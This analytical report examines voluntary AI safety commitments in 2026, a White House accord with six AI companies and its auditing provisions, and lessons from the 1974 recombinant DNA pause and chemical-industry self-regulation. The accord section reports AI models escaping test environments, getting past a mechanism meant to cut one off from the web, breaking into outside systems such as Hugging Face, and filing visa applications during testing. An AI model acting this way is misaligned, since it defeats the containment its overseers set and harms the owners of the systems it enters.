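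A company can avoid the competition-law problem by slowing down on its own, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did in 2026, but it then has no assurance that the others will do the same. If a government imposes the same limit on all of them, they don't need an agreement. Competition law is therefore one of the better arguments for Amodei's move from voluntary coordination in September to legislation in November.

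### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Mandatory testing, for example, might cost a large developer a small share of its budget but keep a new competitor out of the market. Karpf accepted that commercial racing was dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, particularly when the company proposing the rules was winning. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's November proposals had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

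Parts of the proposals don't fit the charge well. The rules would spare companies far from the frontier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from being sued for harm it causes. A company seeking a lenient law for itself would probably have asked for the opposite on both points. But the rules could still burden a company such as Cohere just as it began to catch up, so Gomez has reason to worry about who writes them.

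Mowshowitz himself supports rules like these, but he thinks Anthropic's safety standards are far too low and that by staying in front it draws other companies into racing towards superintelligence. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He believes Anthropic's example improves its rivals enough to outweigh the danger its speed creates for everyone, but this is hard to test.

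In September Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they did not, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". By the end of November Anthropic had slowed down in several ways without any law requiring it to, and OpenAI had paused training before Sacks's challenge. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that both companies acknowledged the competitive disadvantage. These steps count against the idea that the executives wanted only to burden their rivals, but the steps were brief and each company could reverse them at any time.

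## The White House accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a one-page voluntary agreement on how AI companies should oversee their most advanced models. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI was by then part of SpaceX. The companies agreed to put controls on their models and to have an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee check them, but they did not agree to slow development.

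The accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not machines that surpass people, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the term, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

### How the accord came about

The companies signed after a summer in which several of their models had broken into other people's computer systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered outside systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed that models had escaped their test environments. In OpenAI's best-known case, a model breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed in August that the model had got past a mechanism meant to cut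 it off from the web (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*).

Trump had already signed an order in June creating a voluntary review of frontier models before release, 17 months after he revoked Biden's order on AI (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*). On the day of the accord, Vice President JD Vance stressed that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

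It is unclear who drafted the accord. Trump and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, met the executives at the White House, and Trump posted the text on his social media site that evening. The meeting was partly about public fear of AI and partly about local opposition to data centres. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump said the executives had agreed to win communities over by giving money to schools or reducing energy costs. He also backed a rapid expansion of data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The companies therefore made safety promises and received political support for building the computing power they compete with.

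### Four layers inside each company

| Layer | What each company should do | Detail missing from the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release; keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | How strict the controls must be, and what result should stop a release |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | The team's size and authority |
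| Independent outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work | Who qualifies, how much access they get and how often they check |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other layers and make sure the company fixes any problems | Whether the committee must ever delay a model |

The accord lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as risks to monitor, but not AI that speeds up its own development, although that was Amodei's first reason for wanting a slower pace.

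The first layer also covers training, unlike the companies' 2023 promise to test models, which applied only to major public releases. This is relevant because several of the summer's incidents involved models that companies were still testing.

Suppose developers A and B have both signed, and A's controls include a two-month safety test. If A's managers skip it to beat B to market, the internal team or the auditor should notice and tell the board committee. The directors could then insist on the test. But nothing in the four layers requires A to tell B or the public, so B would know no more about A than before. The accord could restrain A only through its own directors, who also have to worry about B getting ahead.

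That still has some value if the problem is executives who ignore their staff. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, says the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' computers. A board committee that received such warnings directly would make them harder to ignore.

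### "Morally binding"

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies "have to self-police". Others may condemn a company that breaks the accord, but the company has broken no contract or regulation and faces no set penalty. Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

Condemnation can hurt a violator if people hear about the breach. But if outsiders caught only one breach in ten, the sanction in the earlier prisoner's dilemma would have to exceed ten points to deter a breach, which is more than winning is worth in that game. Since the auditors' reports go to the board, outsiders may catch few breaches unless someone leaks a report.

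The government could conceivably do more than condemn. The Federal Trade Commission has acted against companies for deceiving consumers by breaking their published privacy policies. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the task force that now handles the accord. But there is no sign that he plans to use this power on AI safety promises, and a company could answer that its promises were worded too generally to have deceived anyone.

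The accord also leaves room for lawmakers to turn its steps into binding rules later, which the text says "may make sense". The companies committed to the steps whether or not that happens. The accord's link to legislation is weaker than that of the 2023 commitments, which the companies meant to last until regulations replaced them.

### Nothing about pace

Earlier in September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had endorsed slower development. The accord covered all four companies less than three weeks later, but only Amodei and Musk personally backed both. Pichai rather than Demis Hassabis signed for Google, and Brockman rather than Sam Altman signed for OpenAI.

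On the day of the signing, Altman told the broadcaster CNBC that OpenAI was "pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model". The company had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before, too early for the halt to be an effect of the accord. Its managers evidently thought delay was sometimes part of safety, but the text their president signed doesn't mention delay.

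Trump's views are probably the main reason the accord set no limit on speed. Hours before the meeting he promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI, and he described a race with China in which there would be no "second place". The companies also had a legal reason to avoid a limit, since rivals who agree to delay their products risk a lawsuit under competition law. Nvidia, which sells chips to the other companies, would also have lost business if they had agreed to train fewer models.

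The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for safety. These meetings could one day make it easier to agree on a slower pace, because companies that share a standard can see what a rival would have to give up to meet it. For now, a company can comply with all four layers and still release models as fast as its controls allow.

### Compared with the commitments of 2023

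| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Seven at first, later 16 | Six, with no Amazon or Microsoft |
| Subject | Testing, security, labelling, public reports and research | Oversight within each company |
| Precision | Specific activities, mostly without amounts or deadlines | Specific bodies, with no dates until December and no standard for their work |
| Verification | Public reports on major models, but no outside check of the promises | An outside check of the controls, but no promise to publish it |
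| Sanction | None | None |

The accord is more precise than the 2023 commitments about who should check a company's work, but less precise about what that work should be. In 2023 the companies promised to test for listed dangers and report the results, whereas in 2026 they promised "robust" controls, with each company deciding what "robust" means.

The accord's verification is better in principle than that of the 2023 commitments, because an auditor's report is stronger evidence than a company's report on itself. But Wang and colleagues could score the 2023 signatories only because the companies had promised to publish information. A similar study of the accord could count teams, auditors and committees, but not determine whether the auditors had found any problems, so a company with poor controls would get a perfect score if it had set up everything the study counted.

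Neither text includes the sanction that promises needed in Han and colleagues' model. Having more people check a promise inside each company does not make up for this if none of them can impose a penalty.

### Choosing the auditor

Each company chooses and hires its own auditor. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord calls the auditor "independent" without defining the word. She heads a firm that sells this kind of assessment, so she stands to gain from stricter rules, but her examples are convincing. A developer could hire a firm to examine a narrow set of controls, get a favourable report and let customers believe the whole system had passed. Or it could hire the firm that had helped design the controls. Two developers could therefore both keep the promise with assessments of very different quality.

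Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, and reports that state what the assessor examined and what the developer excluded. She also thinks the true test comes when an assessor finds something serious and the developer disputes it. An auditor who hopes for a second contract has a reason to soften the finding. The committee of independent directors should help if the auditor reports to it rather than to the managers whose work is under review.

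Some standards for AI audits already exist. The startup AIUC has published a framework that accountants can now combine with an established type of security examination, including new tests every quarter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning a standards body that could certify auditors of frontier models, but it may not exist by 31 December, the companies' deadline for hiring an auditor.

### What the companies had done by early December

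Trump said on 29 September that he would soon name someone to oversee the accord, and that about ten people would join a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise". Five days later he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and other officials including Ferguson (Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force seems to have replaced both the overseer and the committee. Its four leaders are all from the government.

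After an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, the task force took its first action, telling AI companies to report and immediately fix any such behaviour, according to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". The tone was much firmer than the accord's, but no new rule backed the warning.

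The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, would lead a working group on the accord, and that Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence, would build a system for companies to warn the government of hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability" (Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). That report is about the technology and is not an audit of the signatories.

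The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, 65 days after the signing. The task force and the six companies then agreed on the dates that Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| What each company agreed to do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
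| Publicise a dated plan for its technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Aim to convene independent directors, as a board committee, to check compliance | End of January 2027 |

These dates make the accord easier to check. If a company has no auditor on 1 January, it has missed a deadline, however one interprets the word "robust". The roadmaps should also be useful because the companies agreed to announce them, so critics will be able to compare each roadmap with what the company does in 2027.

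The order of the deadlines is odd, however, because the companies must hire auditors a month before they must have standards for the auditors to apply. An auditor hired early could help write better standards, but would then be judging its own work, the conflict of interest that Desai describes. The accord sets no date for the auditors to finish. The board committees have the softest deadline, since a company that "aims" to hold a meeting keeps its word even if the meeting never happens. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that there is no penalty for missing any of the dates.

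By 6 December, no signatory appears to have publicly named an auditor under the accord, and there appear to be no published audits or board committees formed because of it. This was not yet a breach, because the deadlines had not passed. But companies kept releasing models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November, about seven weeks before the company's deadline to have an auditor.

Even if the companies comply fully in January, it would be hard to credit the accord. Rugaber and colleagues observe that the companies were already taking some of its steps or had promised to. OpenAI's board, for example, has had a safety and security committee since 2024, and Anthropic had offered to admit outside evaluators more than two weeks before the signing. The clearest sign that the accord had an effect would be a new control or committee at a company that had shown no interest in one.

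### A start or a settlement?

The signatories' descriptions of the accord are hard to reconcile. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start" and that how to address AI's risks was "still under discussion". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. Trump compared the page to a constitution. Zuckerberg emphasised public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, and Huang said that "safety is how trust is earned".

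The difference between Amodei and Sacks affects the case for a law. The accord's weaknesses are an argument for one if the accord is a start, but a law looks unnecessary if the companies have now accepted responsibility. The text supports either reading because it allows for legislation but also states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Opponents of regulation can therefore quote it, much as Axios warned that they might use the 2023 commitments.

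Outside experts were also divided. Shri Narayanan of the University of Southern California saw a balance between regulation and the freedom to innovate, and said innovation can also make models safer. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that the public should put "so much faith in self-policing" after the summer's hacking, because the consequences will grow as models improve. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Rugaber and colleagues that reducing the harm would take legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics that are driving unsafe decision-making".

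Pascal's objection is the strongest of these, because the accord does not change those dynamics. Every signatory still gains from being first. An auditor who tells a board that its company is cutting corners cannot also assure the board that a rival isn't.

Mandatory reviews would deal with this better, since each company would know that its rivals faced the same test. But there had been little progress toward requiring them by early December. The review created in June was voluntary, the task force's first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, and the updated FRONTIER Act was still a bill in Congress. Amodei published his own proposals for compulsory testing on 30 November, two months after he had signed the accord and called it a start.

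## Evidence from biology, the chemical industry and software engineering

AI declarations are too recent and have too few signatories for researchers to measure their effects well. Older voluntary promises in other fields offer better evidence. Historians have had fifty years to study a research pause that biologists followed in 1974. Economists have compared chemical companies that joined a safety programme with companies that stayed out, and software researchers have tested a code of ethics in a controlled experiment.

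### The biologists' pause of 1974

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different sources, often different species. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The biologist Robert Pollack feared this could spread a cancer-causing gene among people. Mertz and Berg gave up the experiment, as Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

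Berg's group lost its lead by stopping alone. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had discussed a technique that Mertz had helped to develop, cloned bacterial genes. They then cloned frog DNA with John Morrow, another of Berg's students. Berg learned of the frog experiment only afterwards and was upset that he had not been first. His rivals had avoided tumour viruses, so they did not take the risk he had declined. Even so, they overtook a careful team after it stopped, which is what Anthropic said it feared when it withdrew its promise to pause.

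In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists, including Cohen and Boyer, published an open letter in the journal *Science*. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, such as the small rings that carry genes in bacteria.

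For other work with animal DNA, they asked only for caution. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to consider setting up a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

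Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium. It lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, where AI researchers wrote their own principles in 2017. Most of the biologists agreed that research should resume under strict rules.

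The NIH guidelines, issued in July 1976, matched precautions to the danger of each experiment, from ordinary laboratory practice to airlocks and exit showers. Some experiments also required bacteria weakened so that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

The pause is much better evidence of a counterfactual effect than any AI declaration has produced. Several groups had been planning to use the technique on viral and other DNA, and the pause began when the letter appeared and delayed scientists' work. Nobody inspected the laboratories, so "universally observed" may be slightly too strong. But biologists had little to gain from a secret experiment, because credit came from publishing, which would have exposed the breach. AI companies can profit from a model without revealing how or when they trained it.

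### Why the biologists complied

| | Biologists in 1974 | Frontier AI developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to agree | A small network of laboratories, many of whose leaders knew each other | A few companies, but in rival countries |
| What they had to stop | Two types of experiment, described in technical terms | No agreed activity; calls for a pause have used thresholds that are hard to measure |
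| For how long | Until a meeting planned for early 1975 | From six weeks to indefinitely, depending on the proposal |
| What they could lose by waiting | Mainly scientific credit | Customers, investment and perhaps control of a dominant technology |
| Who could penalise them | The NIH, once it had written its guidelines | No single funder or regulator |

The last row explains the guidelines better than it explains the pause. The NIH funded most of this research and could withhold money from anyone who ignored its rules. *Pathogen Security* adds that the rules cover all recombinant DNA work at any institution that takes federal money for it. But the rules did not exist in 1974, so the threat of losing a grant cannot fully explain why scientists stopped and kept their promise for seven months with no formal sanction behind it.

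AI also has a small number of developers, at least within the United States. A government could imitate the NIH by making safety rules a condition of its contracts or of access to public computing power. But those conditions would have less force than the NIH's, because the leading AI companies get most of their money elsewhere.

Another difference is that the biologists' fears faded within a few years. Experience suggested that the dangers were minimal, so the NIH could relax its rules. AI developers expect the dangers to grow, because a more capable model may be more dangerous than the last. A pause "until the hazards are understood" could therefore last much longer for AI.

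### When money entered the field

Commercial interest appeared even during the pause. In November 1974, four months after Cohen and Boyer signed the letter, Stanford applied for a patent on their technique. This broke no promise, since the patent covered work they had already done. But Yi reports that Berg worried the news would derail the safety discussions, and few participants at Asilomar seem to have known about the application.

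Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976, and several teams were soon racing to clone the gene for insulin. Early in 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned rat insulin genes using a carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The first use was apparently a mistake, but they kept working with the clones for about a month after learning of the breach on 4 February, and destroyed them only later. An observer of the young scientists in Boyer's laboratory wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

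Scientists kept a promise to pause in 1974, although neither funding nor enforcement backed it, but broke a rule backed by funding in 1977. This is only one case, but it suggests that the pause succeeded more because the commercial stakes were low than because biologists felt a sense of duty. Today's AI developers are in a position much closer to that of the insulin teams.

The guidelines still changed Genentech's method. Cloning natural human DNA required the strictest class of laboratory, so Boyer turned to artificial genes, which the rules did not restrict in the same way. Arthur Riggs, who helped make them, recalled that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan". The company announced its first success with a human hormone in December 1977. The rules had not slowed Genentech much, but they had moved it to a method that regulators considered less risky. For AI, a rule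 that makes a dangerous method more expensive than a safer one might work better than a rule meant to slow developers down.

### Who was left out

Scientists made almost all the decisions at Asilomar. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and control over research, but did not. In the opening session David Baltimore, one of the organisers, excluded human genetic engineering and military uses from the discussion. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg, who later wrote that researchers had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology".

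Legislators proposed several controls in the 1970s, but Congress passed none of them. Admirers and critics both think the scientists' initiative helped to prevent legislation, but they disagree about whether that was good. *Pathogen Security* presents the lack of legislation as a benefit of self-governance. Blue and Hogan object that people with a stake in the technology set the terms, and they make the same objection to the 2017 AI conference.

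Defenders of Asilomar say that its narrow agenda allowed scientists to agree within four days, and that harsh laws would have held back useful medicine to prevent a danger that turned out to be small. But nobody knew in 1975 that the danger was small. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) also argues that local regulation around Boston helped the biotechnology industry operate there, which casts doubt on the claim that outside rules would have crippled the field.

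James Watson, who had signed the letter, came to regret supporting the moratorium and campaigned against legislation, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. In 2000, many of the original organisers attended a meeting on whether the 1975 approach still worked. Blue and Hogan recount that those present concluded it did not, partly because powerful commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves.

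A binding agreement can fail too. The Biological Weapons Convention came into effect on 26 March 1975, a month after the conference (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The Soviet Union joined it but secretly ran a vast weapons programme. The treaty had no inspections, whereas colleagues would probably notice if a biologist breached the conference's non-binding agreement.

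### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so an accident at one damaged the reputation of all of them. In 1989 the industry's American trade association created Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme, and required every member to adopt it.

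Members agreed to more than 100 management practices. Each company set its own targets, graded its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The pollution code required continuing reductions but did not specify how large. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could satisfy it by using less office paper. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

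King and Lenox could check the results because American law requires factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals. They used data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, and compared members of the association with other chemical companies. They gave more weight to more toxic chemicals and adjusted for each plant's size and type of product.

The companies that joined tended to pollute more than similar companies, and they did not catch up. From 1990, the yearly rate at which non-members cut pollution rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rate rose by only about 2. Members also improved more slowly on a second measure, which compared plants with others of similar size and type, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for lasting differences between companies. The evidence that the programme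 failed to speed up members' progress is therefore stronger than the evidence that it slowed them down.

Emissions across the industry fell by almost half, and King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn attention to the companies that had not joined. If it pushed those companies to improve, comparing them with members would hide some of the programme's benefit.

Another problem is that companies expecting to struggle with pollution may join to get help. They would then look worse than non-members even if the programme had helped them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with this by using reasons for joining that had nothing to do with the plant whose pollution they were measuring. For example, local pressure over a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might lead the whole company to join, but would not directly change how much its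 plant in Louisiana pollutes. The method assumes that cleaning up one plant does not make it much cheaper to clean up another.

Their final results, published in 2013, cover 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with statistically equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase amounted to losing nearly four years of progress. An earlier draft found an increase of 7–9% in air pollution relative to plant size, and only in some versions of the analysis. The size of the effect is uncertain, but neither the draft nor the final paper found that membership reduced pollution on average.

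King and Lenox describe how a voluntary programme could make things worse. Membership makes careful and careless companies look alike, which gives the careless ones a "smoke screen". If campaigners and customers relax when a company joins, the company has less reason to spend money on reducing pollution. Wang and colleagues gave a similar warning about AI companies' commitments.

### Fewer accidents, but little effect from auditors

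Responsible Care did better on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and also allowed for companies' reasons for joining. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

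One possible reason for the contrast with pollution is that an accident is hard to hide and damages the company responsible, whereas slightly higher emissions may go unnoticed. Other companies also have a stake in preventing accidents. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that the harm one chemical company's accident did to other companies grew after a major industry crisis, then shrank after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. AI companies might likewise cooperate more readily to prevent public incidents, such as a model breaking into outside systems, than to prevent corner-cutting that nobody sees.

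From 2005 the association addressed the programme's most obvious weakness by requiring outside auditors to certify its members. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with other chemical plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions. Their data covered 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same period.

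A small effect of certification could have escaped detection, but these results are still a warning for the AI companies now hiring auditors. The chemical auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and reviewing its goals, but did not require its emissions to fall to a particular level. An AI auditor could similarly confirm that a developer has a process for approving releases without judging whether the developer tests its models for long enough.

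King argues in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes combine impartial checks with pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation. The American nuclear industry had both. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, its companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants. King and Lenox report that the institute twice passed its findings to the federal nuclear regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. This fits Han and colleagues' finding that voluntary agreements need a sanction.

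Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has few companies, which makes mutual inspection practical. But regulation had reduced competition between nuclear operators, so they had less to lose by helping one another. AI developers compete harder than nuclear operators or chemical companies did. An AI developer that skips a safety test may win a market, a larger gain than the money a chemical company saved by ignoring the pollution code. Nobody could have discovered that Responsible Care was failing on pollution without the toxic-release data, and outsiders have no equivalent data for AI.

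### Software developers and a code of ethics

Companies' promises depend partly on the engineers who carry them out. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, has a code of ethics to guide such engineers. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested the code's influence in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018).

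"Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?" asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers what they would do in 11 short scenarios, on subjects including code quality, the collection of users' data and the duty to report problems. Some participants saw the ACM code and were told to consider it, while a control group answered without it. The study found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any scenario, among either the students or the professionals.

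*The Ethics of AI Ethics* overstates this result when it treats it as evidence that ethics guidelines have almost no effect. If the professionals were split evenly and a scenario had two possible answers, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 27 percentage points or more. It would probably have missed a code that changed the decision of one developer in ten, and an effect of that size could matter in a team where any member can raise an objection.

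The experiment is most relevant to texts like the Asilomar AI Principles, which also give individuals general advice to apply themselves. AI engineers face similar choices about quality and reporting, usually under more time pressure than someone answering a questionnaire. The experiment is less relevant to company commitments that create a budget or safety team or appoint an auditor, because those can change what happens even if no engineer reads the text.

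Reading a code is also different from making a promise. The participants had not signed anything for the study, no colleague could hold them to an answer, and they had no rival whose behavior they needed to predict. A closer test would have competing teams publicly promise to run a particular safety check, put them under deadline pressure, and record which teams ran it.
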